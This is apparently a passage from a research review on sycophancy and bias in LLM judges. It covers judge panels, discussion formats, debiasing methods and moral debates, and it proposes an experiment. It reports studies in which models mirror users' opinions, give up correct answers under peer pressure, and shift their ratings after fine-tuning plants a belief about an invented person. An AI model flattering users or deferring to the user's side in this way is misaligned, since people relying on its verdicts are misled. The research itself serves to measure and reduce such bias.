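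Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 questions about how one sentence relates to another, such as whether it follows from the other or contradicts it. The reference answer was the one that most of 100 people chose. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, which gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1 ÷ 0.391 ≈ 2.6.

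The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. On three other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points, although an operator needs an answer key to identify that member. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy barely helped. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more correlated.

Even when all nine judges agreed, as they did on 319 questions, they were wrong about 9% of the time. Kohli calculates that independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), all four judges agreed on 70% of sampled conversations about opinion topics, where shared errors are even harder to detect.

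The strongest judges may share the most errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) compared several panels on 400 pairs of responses from RewardBench, a set of comparisons with known answers, and 300 from PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of safety-related preferences. The open-weight panel contained five small models, each with two prompts. The mixed panel combined six frontier models with the five small ones.

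| Panel | Error correlation, RewardBench | Effective votes, RewardBench | Majority accuracy, RewardBench | Majority accuracy, PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten open-weight judges | 0.18 | 3.8 | 60.3% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% | 68.0% |
| Eleven mixed judges | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% | 71.3% |

Adding the five small judges to the six frontier models made the errors more independent and raised majority accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5% on RewardBench and from 67.3% to 71.3% on the safety pairs. On RewardBench, however, the three frontier judges in the table were more accurate still, because each was right about 92% of the time. They had far fewer effective votes, but that number measures how much the errors overlap, not how accurate the panel is.

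A panel can also be worthwhile when its judges' errors are heavily correlated. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check product data. They had only about 2.6 effective votes, yet the panel outperformed every individual judge. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so changing families added more information than changing prompts. Kohli found a much smaller difference between families.

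Asking the same model repeatedly adds even less. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) reports that 16 votes amounted to 1.9 to 2.6 effective votes when judges predicted the results of product experiments. Training a judge may help more than adding judges. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of people's preferences about advertising in chatbot responses, one 8-billion-parameter judge trained on such preferences outperformed the majority vote of eight judges without that training.

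None of these correlations measures how a user's opinion affects the judges. Judges with uncorrelated errors could still all favor the user's opinion, as in the voting calculation. An operator choosing a panel has to measure each judge's opinion shift as well as its accuracy.

### Review and discussion

No published experiment appears to have tested how a user's own opinion affects a panel of judges. *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It tested panels that used discussion or review with a bandwagon cue taken from *Justice or Prejudice?*, a claim that most people favoured one of two answers.

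In the discussion, one model gave a verdict and a second model, the critic, responded with its own assessment. The critic's instructions encouraged it to disagree. After three rounds, the first model's final verdict became the result. In the review, another judge, the reviewer, read verdicts from two to four models and either selected one or wrote its own. Every model, including the reviewer, read the cue. The four models were GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output.

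Ma and colleagues tested three other changes to the prompt: swapping the order of the answers, lengthening one answer, and telling the judges to reason before comparing. The table shows how much each design increased the flip rate compared with a single judge, in percentage points. The averages cover 919 pairs of answers from two datasets.

| Change to the prompt | Discussion, after one exchange | Review |
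|---|---|---|
| Claim that most people favour one answer | +4.4 | +2.6 |
| Answers in the opposite order | +9.4 | −0.1 |
| One answer lengthened | +8.4 | +1.1 |
| Instruction to reason first | +11.1 | +2.0 |

The bandwagon cue had the smallest increase in flip rate under discussion but the largest under review. Averaging the published results gives a flip rate of 26.8% for a single judge, 31.2% after one exchange and 30.9% after three, so further discussion barely reduced the increase. Review raised the rate less, and with four judges and a reviewer that wrote its own verdict, the increase was too small to distinguish from chance. Neither design made the judges more resistant to the cue overall.

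Ma and colleagues conclude that discussion amplifies bias, but their measure can't fully establish this. It counts every changed verdict, including changes away from the majority, and doesn't subtract the changes that would occur if the panel judged the same prompt twice. A discussion with a critic told to disagree could make verdicts less stable without making them more biased. The largest increase came from the instruction to reason first, which favours neither answer, so instability probably explains at least part of the result. Measuring the direction of each change would help separate bias from instability.

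A critic without the bias can help. Ma and colleagues used a modified model as the critic, one whose verdicts do not depend on the order of the answers. On one dataset, GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict in both orders 79% of the time alone, 65% after three rounds with another copy of itself, and 83% after three rounds with the modified critic. The benefit was less clear for Llama, which was still slightly less consistent with the modified critic than alone on the other dataset. Adding the modified model to the review panel made little difference, partly because the reviewers selected its verdicts less often than chance.

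This suggests pairing a judge that has read the user's opinion with a critic that hasn't, although nobody seems to have tried it. The operator would also have to remove the opinion from the judge's messages to the critic, because a judge that writes "the user is right to favour the ban" passes the opinion on.

A blinded judge can still be influenced by the user's opinion if it defers to another judge that the user has swayed. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) cites experiments in which models abandoned correct answers under peer pressure, even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones. The definition of sycophancy in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) covers this kind of deference, as well as judges repeating a confident or polished response despite its errors. Anonymising the exchange, as Choi and colleagues did, hides who gave a verdict but not the verdict itself. Independent voting avoids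 the problem because judges don't see each other's verdicts.

### Discussion does not average opposite biases

An operator might hope that judges with opposite biases would correct each other through discussion. *Beyond Consensus* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea with a strict judge and a lenient one, both copies of the same model with different instructions. After an initial assessment, the judges exchanged scores and reasons for four rounds. The final score was the average of their last scores.

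The judges rated 600 Korean essays and 700 news summaries on a scale of 1 to 5. The table shows results averaged over six models. Error is the root mean square difference from human ratings.

| Method | Error, essays | Error, summaries | Average score, essays | Average score, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | – | – | 3.49 | 4.29 |
| Single judge | 0.64 | 0.68 | 3.35 | 3.94 |
| Strict judge alone | 0.97 | 0.88 | 2.73 | 3.67 |
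| Lenient judge alone | 0.58 | 0.50 | 3.57 | 4.23 |
| Strict and lenient judges in discussion | 0.94 | 0.81 | 2.90 | 3.83 |
| Two neutral judges in discussion | 0.73 | 0.69 | 3.25 | 3.96 |

The ordinary single judge matched human ratings better than the panels that held discussions. It also ranked the texts more like people did, with a rank correlation of 0.50 on the essays, compared with 0.42 for the strict and lenient pair. The lenient judge had the lowest error, possibly because the human ratings were high, but it ranked the texts less well than the ordinary single judge.

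The strict judge influenced the discussion more than the lenient one. The scores the two judges gave alone average about 3.15 for the essays and 3.95 for the summaries, but the scores after discussion were 2.90 and 3.83. Song and colleagues say that the lenient instructions changed scores only about a tenth as much as the strict ones, but they measured both changes from the human ratings. Measured from the single judge's scores, the lenient instructions raised the summary scores by 0.29 and the strict ones lowered them by 0.26. The two sets of instructions therefore had about equally strong effects on the summaries, yet the scores after discussion were still closer to the strict judge's.

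Two neutral judges performed almost as well as the single judge, so most of the loss came from the roles, not the discussion. The pattern varied by model. Two neutral copies of Qwen3.5 27B matched human ratings better than one did, and the strict and lenient roles barely changed Gemma 3 27B's error on the essays. Hiding each judge's numerical scores from the other increased the average error on both tasks.

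These judges scored single texts and read no user opinion. Still, the experiment gives reason to doubt that a discussion between a judge that leans toward the user and one told to oppose the user would end in the middle. Collecting their scores independently and averaging them is a safer way to try to cancel opposite biases.

### Adjusting judges toward a consensus

*UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents another approach, Unsupervised Debiasing Alignment, which adjusts each judge toward the panel's collective view without human labels. It is designed for ranking models after many comparisons, not for deciding a single debate.

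The starting point is the Elo system, best known from chess. Each judge keeps a rating for every model and updates it after each comparison:

change in rating = K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the expected result depends on the current ratings, and K is normally fixed at 32. If two models have equal ratings, the expected result is 0.5, so the winner gains 32 × (1 − 0.5) = 16 points.

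In UDA, a small neural network chooses K and replaces the result with a number between 0 and 1. If it chose a K of 10 and a result of 0.7, the same winner would gain only 10 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 2 points. The network receives representations of the two answers and of the judge's own answer to the same question, so it can give less credit for a win by an answer that resembles the judge's own. Training moves each judge's ratings toward the average of all the judges' ordinary Elo ratings.

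Zhang and colleagues had ten models answer questions and judge one another. On 100 new questions, UDA reduced the standard deviation between judges' ratings by 63% and raised the judges' average correlation with human ratings from 0.65 to 0.81, but the plain average of the ten judges' ratings had a correlation of 0.89. Someone who can run all ten judges would therefore do better to average their ratings. UDA is more useful for correcting one judge when running the whole panel would cost too much.

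The method can't remove a bias that most of the judges share, and Zhang and colleagues warn that it might reinforce one. Their simplified model shows why:

new bias = α × (judge's own bias) + (1 − α) × (average bias of the panel)

The number α lies between 0 and 1, and a lower value pulls the judge more strongly toward the consensus. With α = 0.5, three invented panels would change as follows:

| Biases before | Average | Biases after |
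|---|---|---|
| +12, 0, −12 | 0 | +6, 0, −6 |
| +12, +12, +12 | +12 | +12, +12, +12 |
| +12, +12, 0 | +8 | +10, +10, +4 |

In the last panel, the user's opinion might have swayed two judges while the operator hid it from the third. The adjustment then slightly reduces the bias of the first two and gives the third a bias it did not have. The total bias is still 24, although the judges now agree more closely.

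Judges can agree more closely while judging worse, which Zhang and colleagues call a false consensus. When they removed the information about the judge's own answer from their method, the standard deviation fell by 66%, slightly more than with the full method. But the correlation with human ratings dropped to 0.51, below the 0.65 that the judges achieved without any adjustment.

### Testing a panel on debates

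An operator can test panels by running each judge separately on the same debates, with the user favouring A, favouring B and stating no opinion. The operator can then use the saved verdicts to calculate the opinion shift and flip rate of any voting panel made up of these judges, without running them again. Verdicts on blinded prompts also let the operator compare panels with different numbers of blinded judges. Panels that use review or discussion need their own runs because the judges affect one another.

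The operator should treat each debate as one observation, however many judges vote on it. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of 100 response pairs, each with ten judges' votes, and tested whether the judges favoured the reference response. For one category of questions, treating all 1,000 votes as independent gave a statistically significant result in 79% of the sets, compared with 52% when each pair counted once. An operator who treated votes as independent could conclude that a panel had reduced the opinion shift when the difference was due to chance.

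## Whether the effects hold for open-ended moral arguments

Most experiments on the five methods used questions with known answers, so researchers could check whether a judge that stopped following the user's opinion also became more accurate. Debates about euthanasia or eating meat have no known answers to check against, which limits what developers can measure and how they can train a judge. It also makes a low opinion shift harder to interpret.

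### What an answer key adds

A study of disputed but checkable claims shows how much researchers rely on an answer key. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. They judged claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o debated the claim. In the others, called consultancy, a single copy argued for one side, which was correct about half the time.

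| Result | Debate | Consultancy | Needs an answer key? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 70.1% | 60.0% | Yes |
| Sessions in which a right answer became wrong (mainstream participants) | 8.6% | 22.9% | Yes |
| Sessions in which the answer changed (mainstream participants) | 24.1% | 38.3% | No |
| Sessions in which the answer changed (sceptical participants) | 28.2% | 34.8% | No |

The last two rows show that people changed their answers less often after a debate. We need the first two rows to tell whether debate protected right answers or just made people stubborn.

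Rahman and colleagues also tested model judges, which were right 69.8% of the time with no persona and 78.5% of the time when they played people with particular backgrounds and beliefs about COVID-19. In moral debates, an experimenter could measure whether such personas changed the verdicts, but not whether they improved them.

The lack of an answer key also affects training, because a developer can't discard the moral claims that a judge gets wrong, as Wei and colleagues did with factual ones. Experimenters can still swap the user's stated opinion and check whether the verdict changes, since this test doesn't depend on which side is right. But a stable verdict could come from an impartial judge or from one that ignores both the user and the arguments. Low accuracy reveals the second kind of judge on factual questions, but on moral questions the experimenter must also change the arguments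 to tell the two apart.

### Whether a moral opinion can be evidence

Counting every shift toward the user as an error assumes that the user's moral opinion gives the judge no reason to change its verdict. Philosophers discuss this assumption in work on moral testimony, which concerns whether people should form moral beliefs on someone else's word.

Hills (2009), in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology*, describes Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat, hears from a trustworthy friend that it is wrong, and believes her without thinking further. Hills allows that Eleanor might gain knowledge this way, but she would not understand why eating meat is wrong, so she couldn't explain her view or work out what it implies for leather or milk. A judge that votes for a side because the user does has the same shortcoming. Its verdict doesn't contain the assessment of the two arguments that the user asked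 for.

McGrath (2011) raises a different problem in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism*. We can test a weather forecaster's reliability by waiting for the weather, but we have no independent check on moral opinions. To apply Bayes' rule, a judge would need to know how often the user is right about moral questions. If it estimated this by comparing the user's opinions with its own, it would give the most weight to users who already agreed with it.

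In *A Defense of Moral Deference*, Enoch (2014) argues that if someone else is more likely to be right about a moral question, a person who insists on their own judgement exposes others to a greater risk of being wronged. This is a good reason to listen to a reliable adviser when deciding how to act, but a weaker reason to defer when judging who argued better, because a debater can argue badly for the right side.

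Some moral opinions also summarise experience that the judge lacks. Jones (1999), in *Second-Hand Moral Knowledge*, discusses a man who relies on the women in his shared house to recognise sexist behaviour that he tends to miss. A judge can use such experience if the user describes it. The debaters can dispute a description such as "He interrupted every woman on the panel and none of the men", whereas "he's sexist" mostly reveals which side the user is on.

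A judge of arguments can therefore reasonably try not to let the user's opinion affect its verdicts, even if moral testimony is sometimes good evidence. A service that advises people on what to do might need a different standard.

### Verdicts that follow the judge's own beliefs

A judge that ignores the user may still favor its own prior belief. Debates that Carro and colleagues ran on 145 subjective questions show how stable such verdicts can be. Their judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, decided each question repeatedly while different models argued the two sides. In sequential debates, the second debater could read the first one's argument before writing its own, while in simultaneous debates, neither could see what the other was writing in that round.

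| Format | Verdicts per question | Agreement between verdicts | Agreement expected from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 8 | 77.7% | 64% |
| Sequential debate | 12 | 85.9% | 61% |
| Simultaneous debate | 24 | 84.5% | 58% |

The last column assumes that agreement means the share of verdicts for whichever side won more often. With an even number n of coin tosses, the average share is:

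expected agreement = 1/2 + C(n, n/2) ÷ 2ⁿ⁺¹

C(n, n/2) is the number of ways to choose half of the tosses. For eight tosses, the formula gives 1/2 + 70/512 ≈ 64%. The judge was well above chance in all three formats, although the margin was smallest in consultancy.

Carro and colleagues conclude that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role. That is plausible, but they measured the four debaters' beliefs, not the judge's. They also discarded every question on which rewording changed any debater's view, which probably left questions that models find easier to decide. As they point out, some positions are easier to defend. If one side nearly always has the better case, even a judge that responds only to arguments will give stable verdicts.

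Another result fits the idea that belief mattered. Debaters won more often when they defended positions they had favoured beforehand. Yet when GPT-5 compared each model's arguments for and against its own position, it rated those against as clearer and more relevant. If Claude 3.5 Haiku shared many of the debaters' beliefs, they could have won when defending those beliefs despite having weaker arguments. Carro and colleagues suggest that arguing against a belief may take more effort and produce more elaborate arguments, but neither explanation has been tested directly.

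In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the influence of belief more directly. They assembled 27,756 arguments about 1,263 claims, some subjective, some harmful and some misinformation. They then had 15 models rate how persuasive the arguments were, from 1 to 7. In one example, a model gave the sentence "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" a 1 and the same sentence with "cannot" a 6. Human raters gave both a 1 because neither sentence offers a reason.

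Negated versions of the harmful claims and misinformation scored up to 3.4 points higher than the originals, depending on the model. Zahraei and colleagues tried four prompts, including one that told the judge to rate rhetoric regardless of agreement, but none removed the gap for these claims. Instructions to set agreement aside widened the gap in 35% to 43% of conditions. When models gave bare assertions high scores, they usually mentioned the lack of evidence in their explanations.

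Because a judge might reasonably find a true claim more persuasive than a false one, Zahraei and colleagues tested beliefs about an invented person, Dr. Soriel Anvik. They fine-tuned OLMo-3 7B on 1,002 documents praising him. In two extreme cases, the model's score for the unsupported sentence "Soriel Anvik is honest" rose from 1 to 6, and its score for a strong argument against him fell from 7 to 1. Training on 836 critical documents had the opposite effect. The average shifts were between about 1.0 and 1.7 points. Training made 40 passes through the documents in one case and 500 in the other, so the experiment shows that beliefs can cause this bias but not how strong the effect is after ordinary training.

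The same bias appeared in debates about misinformation and harmful stereotypes. Seven models scored two debaters whose speeches had the same structure, and they gave the true side higher scores. In the debates about harmful stereotypes, the gap was 2.22 points for Gemma 2 9B and 0.36 for OLMo-3 7B. Asking for explicit reasoning made the bias worse in 40% of conditions and raised OLMo's gap to 2.86. An operator who uses written reasoning to make a model judge moral arguments more fairly should check that it doesn't increase the bias.

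### Judges on questions that divide people

Prior belief may matter less when a model has no strong view. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on questions that divide people. The moral questions included 100 stories from the forum about bad behaviour and 43 dilemmas on which no answer had more than 70% support.

Each model could stay neutral in every role. It could call the question debatable when answering, declare a tie when comparing two answers or judging a three-round debate, and give both answers the same score when scoring them separately. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of neutral results on the moral questions, compared with answering directly.

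| Model | Comparing two answers | Scoring answers separately | Judging a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −45 | +13 | −57 |
| GPT-4o | −54 | −42 | −53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −34 | −4 | −30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −58 | −28 | −3 |
| Mistral 7B | −69 | −58 | −67 |

A chat model that calls euthanasia a difficult question may still favor one side when it judges a debate on the topic. But picking a winner isn't necessarily biased, because one debater may have answered the objections when the other did not, even if the moral question remains open.

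Radharapu and colleagues also report that judges keep their initial stance whichever models debate. Their evidence is the share of ties across all the topics, which stayed between 8% and 11% when Claude was the judge and between 62% and 65% when Llama 3.1 8B was, regardless of who debated. This shows that how often a judge declares a tie depends little on the debaters, but not that the judge kept choosing the same side, because the share of ties is the same whichever side wins the remaining debates.

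A smaller check used single words such as "yes" and "no" in place of the full answers. GPT-4o gave both words very low scores. If belief alone had determined its scores, it should have rated the word it agreed with much higher, as the models did with the sentences about bleach. The results may differ because models have firm beliefs about bleach and COVID-19 but not about questions that divide people. Neither study varied the strength of a judge's belief on a single set of questions, so this explanation is a guess.

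### Moral questions and the user's side

Li and colleagues came closest to testing how hiding the user affects moral judgments. They compared detached and user-facing judgments of the same forum posts, but only the detached version asked for an evaluation, which weakens the comparison.

Li and colleagues avoided that weakness in a second part of the experiment by keeping the user's post the same and changing only a system message describing how the user had been feeling. Averaged over the seven models, the share of critical judgments that disappeared rose by another 12.9 points when the message described the user as lonely, 10.3 as distressed, and 7.8 as joyful. Since even joy had an effect, some of the increase may come from mentioning any feeling. Someone blinding a moral dispute should remove the user's current mood along with their opinion, unless the mood is part of the dispute.

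Li and colleagues also used 400 posts stating unpopular opinions. When an opinion was presented as the user's own, models that had disagreed with it in the detached version partly agreed or took no stance, but rarely endorsed it. When the system message described the user as angry, the share of GPT-4o's disagreements that turned into no stance rose by 63.2 points. A judge could similarly declare a tie when the user's side should lose. An experimenter who counts only wins for A would miss this when the user favours A, because changing a win for B to a tie leaves A's total unchanged. Counting a tie as half a win for each side would capture the change.

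Even the detached judgments differed widely between models. On the same posts, Qwen 2.5 7B judged that the narrator had acted wrongly in 58% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%. Hiding the user's identity does not reduce this difference, so the choice of judge can matter as much as who the user is.

*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* tests how assistants respond to users who argue for their views. Claude Opus 4.6 played a supporter, an opponent and an undecided user in five-turn conversations with 13 assistants. The 38 topics included abortion, euthanasia, veganism and animal testing. An assistant counted as mirroring the user on a topic if it ended up agreeing with both the supporter and the opponent. The median assistant did so on 50% of topics when the user asked for its opinion and on 79% when the user argued without asking. On euthanasia and veganism,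 most of the larger models mirrored the user even when asked for their own opinion.

These percentages are not opinion shifts, because the supporter and the opponent made different arguments and each gave the assistant only one side, so it may have been responding to a good case. However, the quality of the case mattered little when the assistant had no position of its own. Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded such assistants in 83.6% of conversations, and a much smaller model, Sabiazinho-4, did so in 77.3%. The gap was wider when the assistant already had a position, with rates of 71.0% and 58.6%. This suggests that almost any argument from the user can easily sway an undecided model, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the argument from the effect of the user's endorsement of it.

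A debate judge reads a reply to every argument, which should make one-sided persuasion harder. In the COVID-19 experiment, people were less easily misled by a debate than by a single advisor. While the user argued, Claude Haiku 4.5 mirrored them on 7.9% of topics but Llama 4 Maverick did so on 94.7%, so it is worth testing several models before choosing a judge for moral debates.

### Moral tests of the five methods

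*ELEPHANT* (2025) tested six ways of reducing sycophancy, including prompts and fine-tuning, on stories from the same forum and found that their effectiveness varied. It treats the forum's verdicts as correct answers, which makes accuracy measurable, but only as agreement with the forum's users. *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?*, by Rescala, Ribeiro and colleagues, found that models could tell strong debate arguments from weak ones about as well as people could, and that combining several models' predictions gave better results than people achieved.

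| Method | Nearest moral test | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the user's opinion | Yes: Christian and Mazor's 60 disputes between two people | Debates about general moral questions |
| Hiding who argued each side | None known | Moral debates with and without labels |
| Fine-tuning | Partly: the forum stories in *ELEPHANT* | A judge comparing two arguments |
| Warning in the prompt | Yes: Christian and Mazor's disputes, where instructions worked less well than blinding | Debates about general moral questions |
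| Steering activations | Partly: Kelkar and colleagues' philosophical questions | Arguments for the two sides |
| Several judges | Partly: the debate arguments used by Rescala and colleagues | A user who states an opinion |

A longer search might fill some of these gaps. Some methods seem more likely than others to carry over to moral debates.

Blinding should carry over best, because a judge that reads identical prompts can't respond to a difference between users. Making the prompts identical is difficult because moral disagreements often affect the choice of words, as in "assisted dying" and "assisted suicide", or "fetus" and "unborn child". The operator should use the same neutral term in the question for every user but keep the debaters' own terms, since their choice of words may be part of their case.

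Fine-tuning has some support, because Wei and colleagues' training on factual claims also reduced agreement with users on opinion questions. A judge trained this way could still ignore the user's opinion and vote for its own. A warning can also cover the judge's own view, but Zahraei and colleagues' results suggest that the judge may not be able to follow it.

There is too little evidence on steering to support a prediction. Steering had less effect than expected on zoos, Buchan's one moral topic, and *Beacon*'s claim about ideological questions is based on very few errors. A panel should help with prior beliefs when its members disagree, as models did about the forum posts. It would not help with an opinion that sways every member, because voting can amplify a shared bias.

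### A test on moral debates

A single experiment could compare all five methods by changing the user's opinion and the quality of the arguments separately. It would have these steps:

1. Choose 800 moral questions on which people disagree, and record which side each judge favours before it reads any arguments. Use separate questions for training and tuning.
2. Have a model from a different family than the judge write a case for each side, with equal lengths and no information about the user.
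3. Make two more versions of each debate, one with a flaw planted in A's case and one with a comparable flaw in B's. The flaw could be a contradiction, an irrelevant reason or a failure to answer the main objection.
4. Ask people who don't know where the flaws are to find them, and discard debates in which they can't.
5. Give each version to the judge with a user who favours A, a user who favours B and a user who states no opinion. Vary whether the opinion comes before or after the arguments.
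6. Run every prompt with the arguments in both orders, and repeat some prompts unchanged to measure chance variation.
7. Repeat the test with each method, and with no method for comparison. To test the hiding of identities, add source labels to the debates and swap those as well.

Three versions, three kinds of user and two orders give 800 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 14,400 verdicts for each judge and method, before repeats. Voting panels need no extra runs.

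*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) provides a precedent for the swaps. It presents 500 controversial criminal cases to simulated jurors, changing the defendant's background while keeping the evidence in each case the same. The planted flaws serve a different purpose, which *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes for hard legal questions. A decision-maker should be open to compelling arguments without being overly impressionable, so an experimenter has to measure both openness and impressionability.

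The flaws provide a partial answer key. Nobody has to know which moral position is right, only which argument contains the flaw. The judge's response to the flaws has the same form as the opinion shift:

flaw response = P(verdict for A, given a flaw in B's case) − P(verdict for A, given a flaw in A's case)

A judge has a flaw response of zero if it always votes for its prior belief, always votes with the user, or votes at random. A judge that always votes against the flawed case scores 100 points. The table shows how an experimenter could interpret some invented results.

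| Condition | Opinion shift | Flaw response | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No method | 30 points | 50 points | The judge responds to both the user and the arguments |
| Method W | 4 points | 52 points | It mostly ignores the user and still responds to the arguments |
| Method X | 4 points | 10 points | It now ignores most of the arguments too |
| Method Y | 28 points | 75 points | It notices more flaws but still follows the user |
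| Method Z | −20 points | 50 points | It overcorrects and votes against the user |

Without the planted flaws, methods W and X would look equally good. If the judge's verdicts under a method like X match the side it favoured before reading the arguments, the method has probably replaced the user's opinion with the judge's own.

The number of debates determines how small a difference the experiment can detect. For one order of the arguments and no ties, let d be the flip rate and s the opinion shift, both as fractions, and n the number of debates. Then:

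standard error of the shift = √[(d − s²) ÷ n]

If 20% of verdicts flip and the shift is 10 points, the standard error with 200 debates is √[(0.20 − 0.01) ÷ 200] ≈ 3.1 points, so the 95% margin of error is about ±6 points. With 800 debates, it is about ±3 points. With only 200 debates, researchers could detect the shift but would often fail to distinguish a method that halved it from one that had no effect.

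Planted flaws could also help with training. A developer could reward a judge for voting against the flawed case, with the user's stated opinion favouring each side equally often, much as Wei and colleagues did with true and false claims. The test would then need different kinds of flaw from those used in training, because a judge trained to spot contradictions might learn only to do that.

Some users in the experiment should report a relevant fact instead of an opinion. In a debate about consent, for example, the user could mention that the hospital gave patients the form after the operation. A good method would let that fact affect the verdict as much as it did without the method. If the effect disappears, the method has removed the influence of testimony as well as opinion.

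A judge that finds every planted flaw might still be poor at weighing two reasonable positions, such as one based on autonomy and one based on welfare. Arguments from real disagreements would make a useful second test. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compares models' judgments with human labels of whether a reply changed the poster's view. It reports separately how often models accept replies that succeeded and replies that failed. The labels record what persuaded someone, which may not have been the better moral argument. But if a method made a judge reject both kinds of reply more often, that would suggest it had made the judge less open to argument in general.
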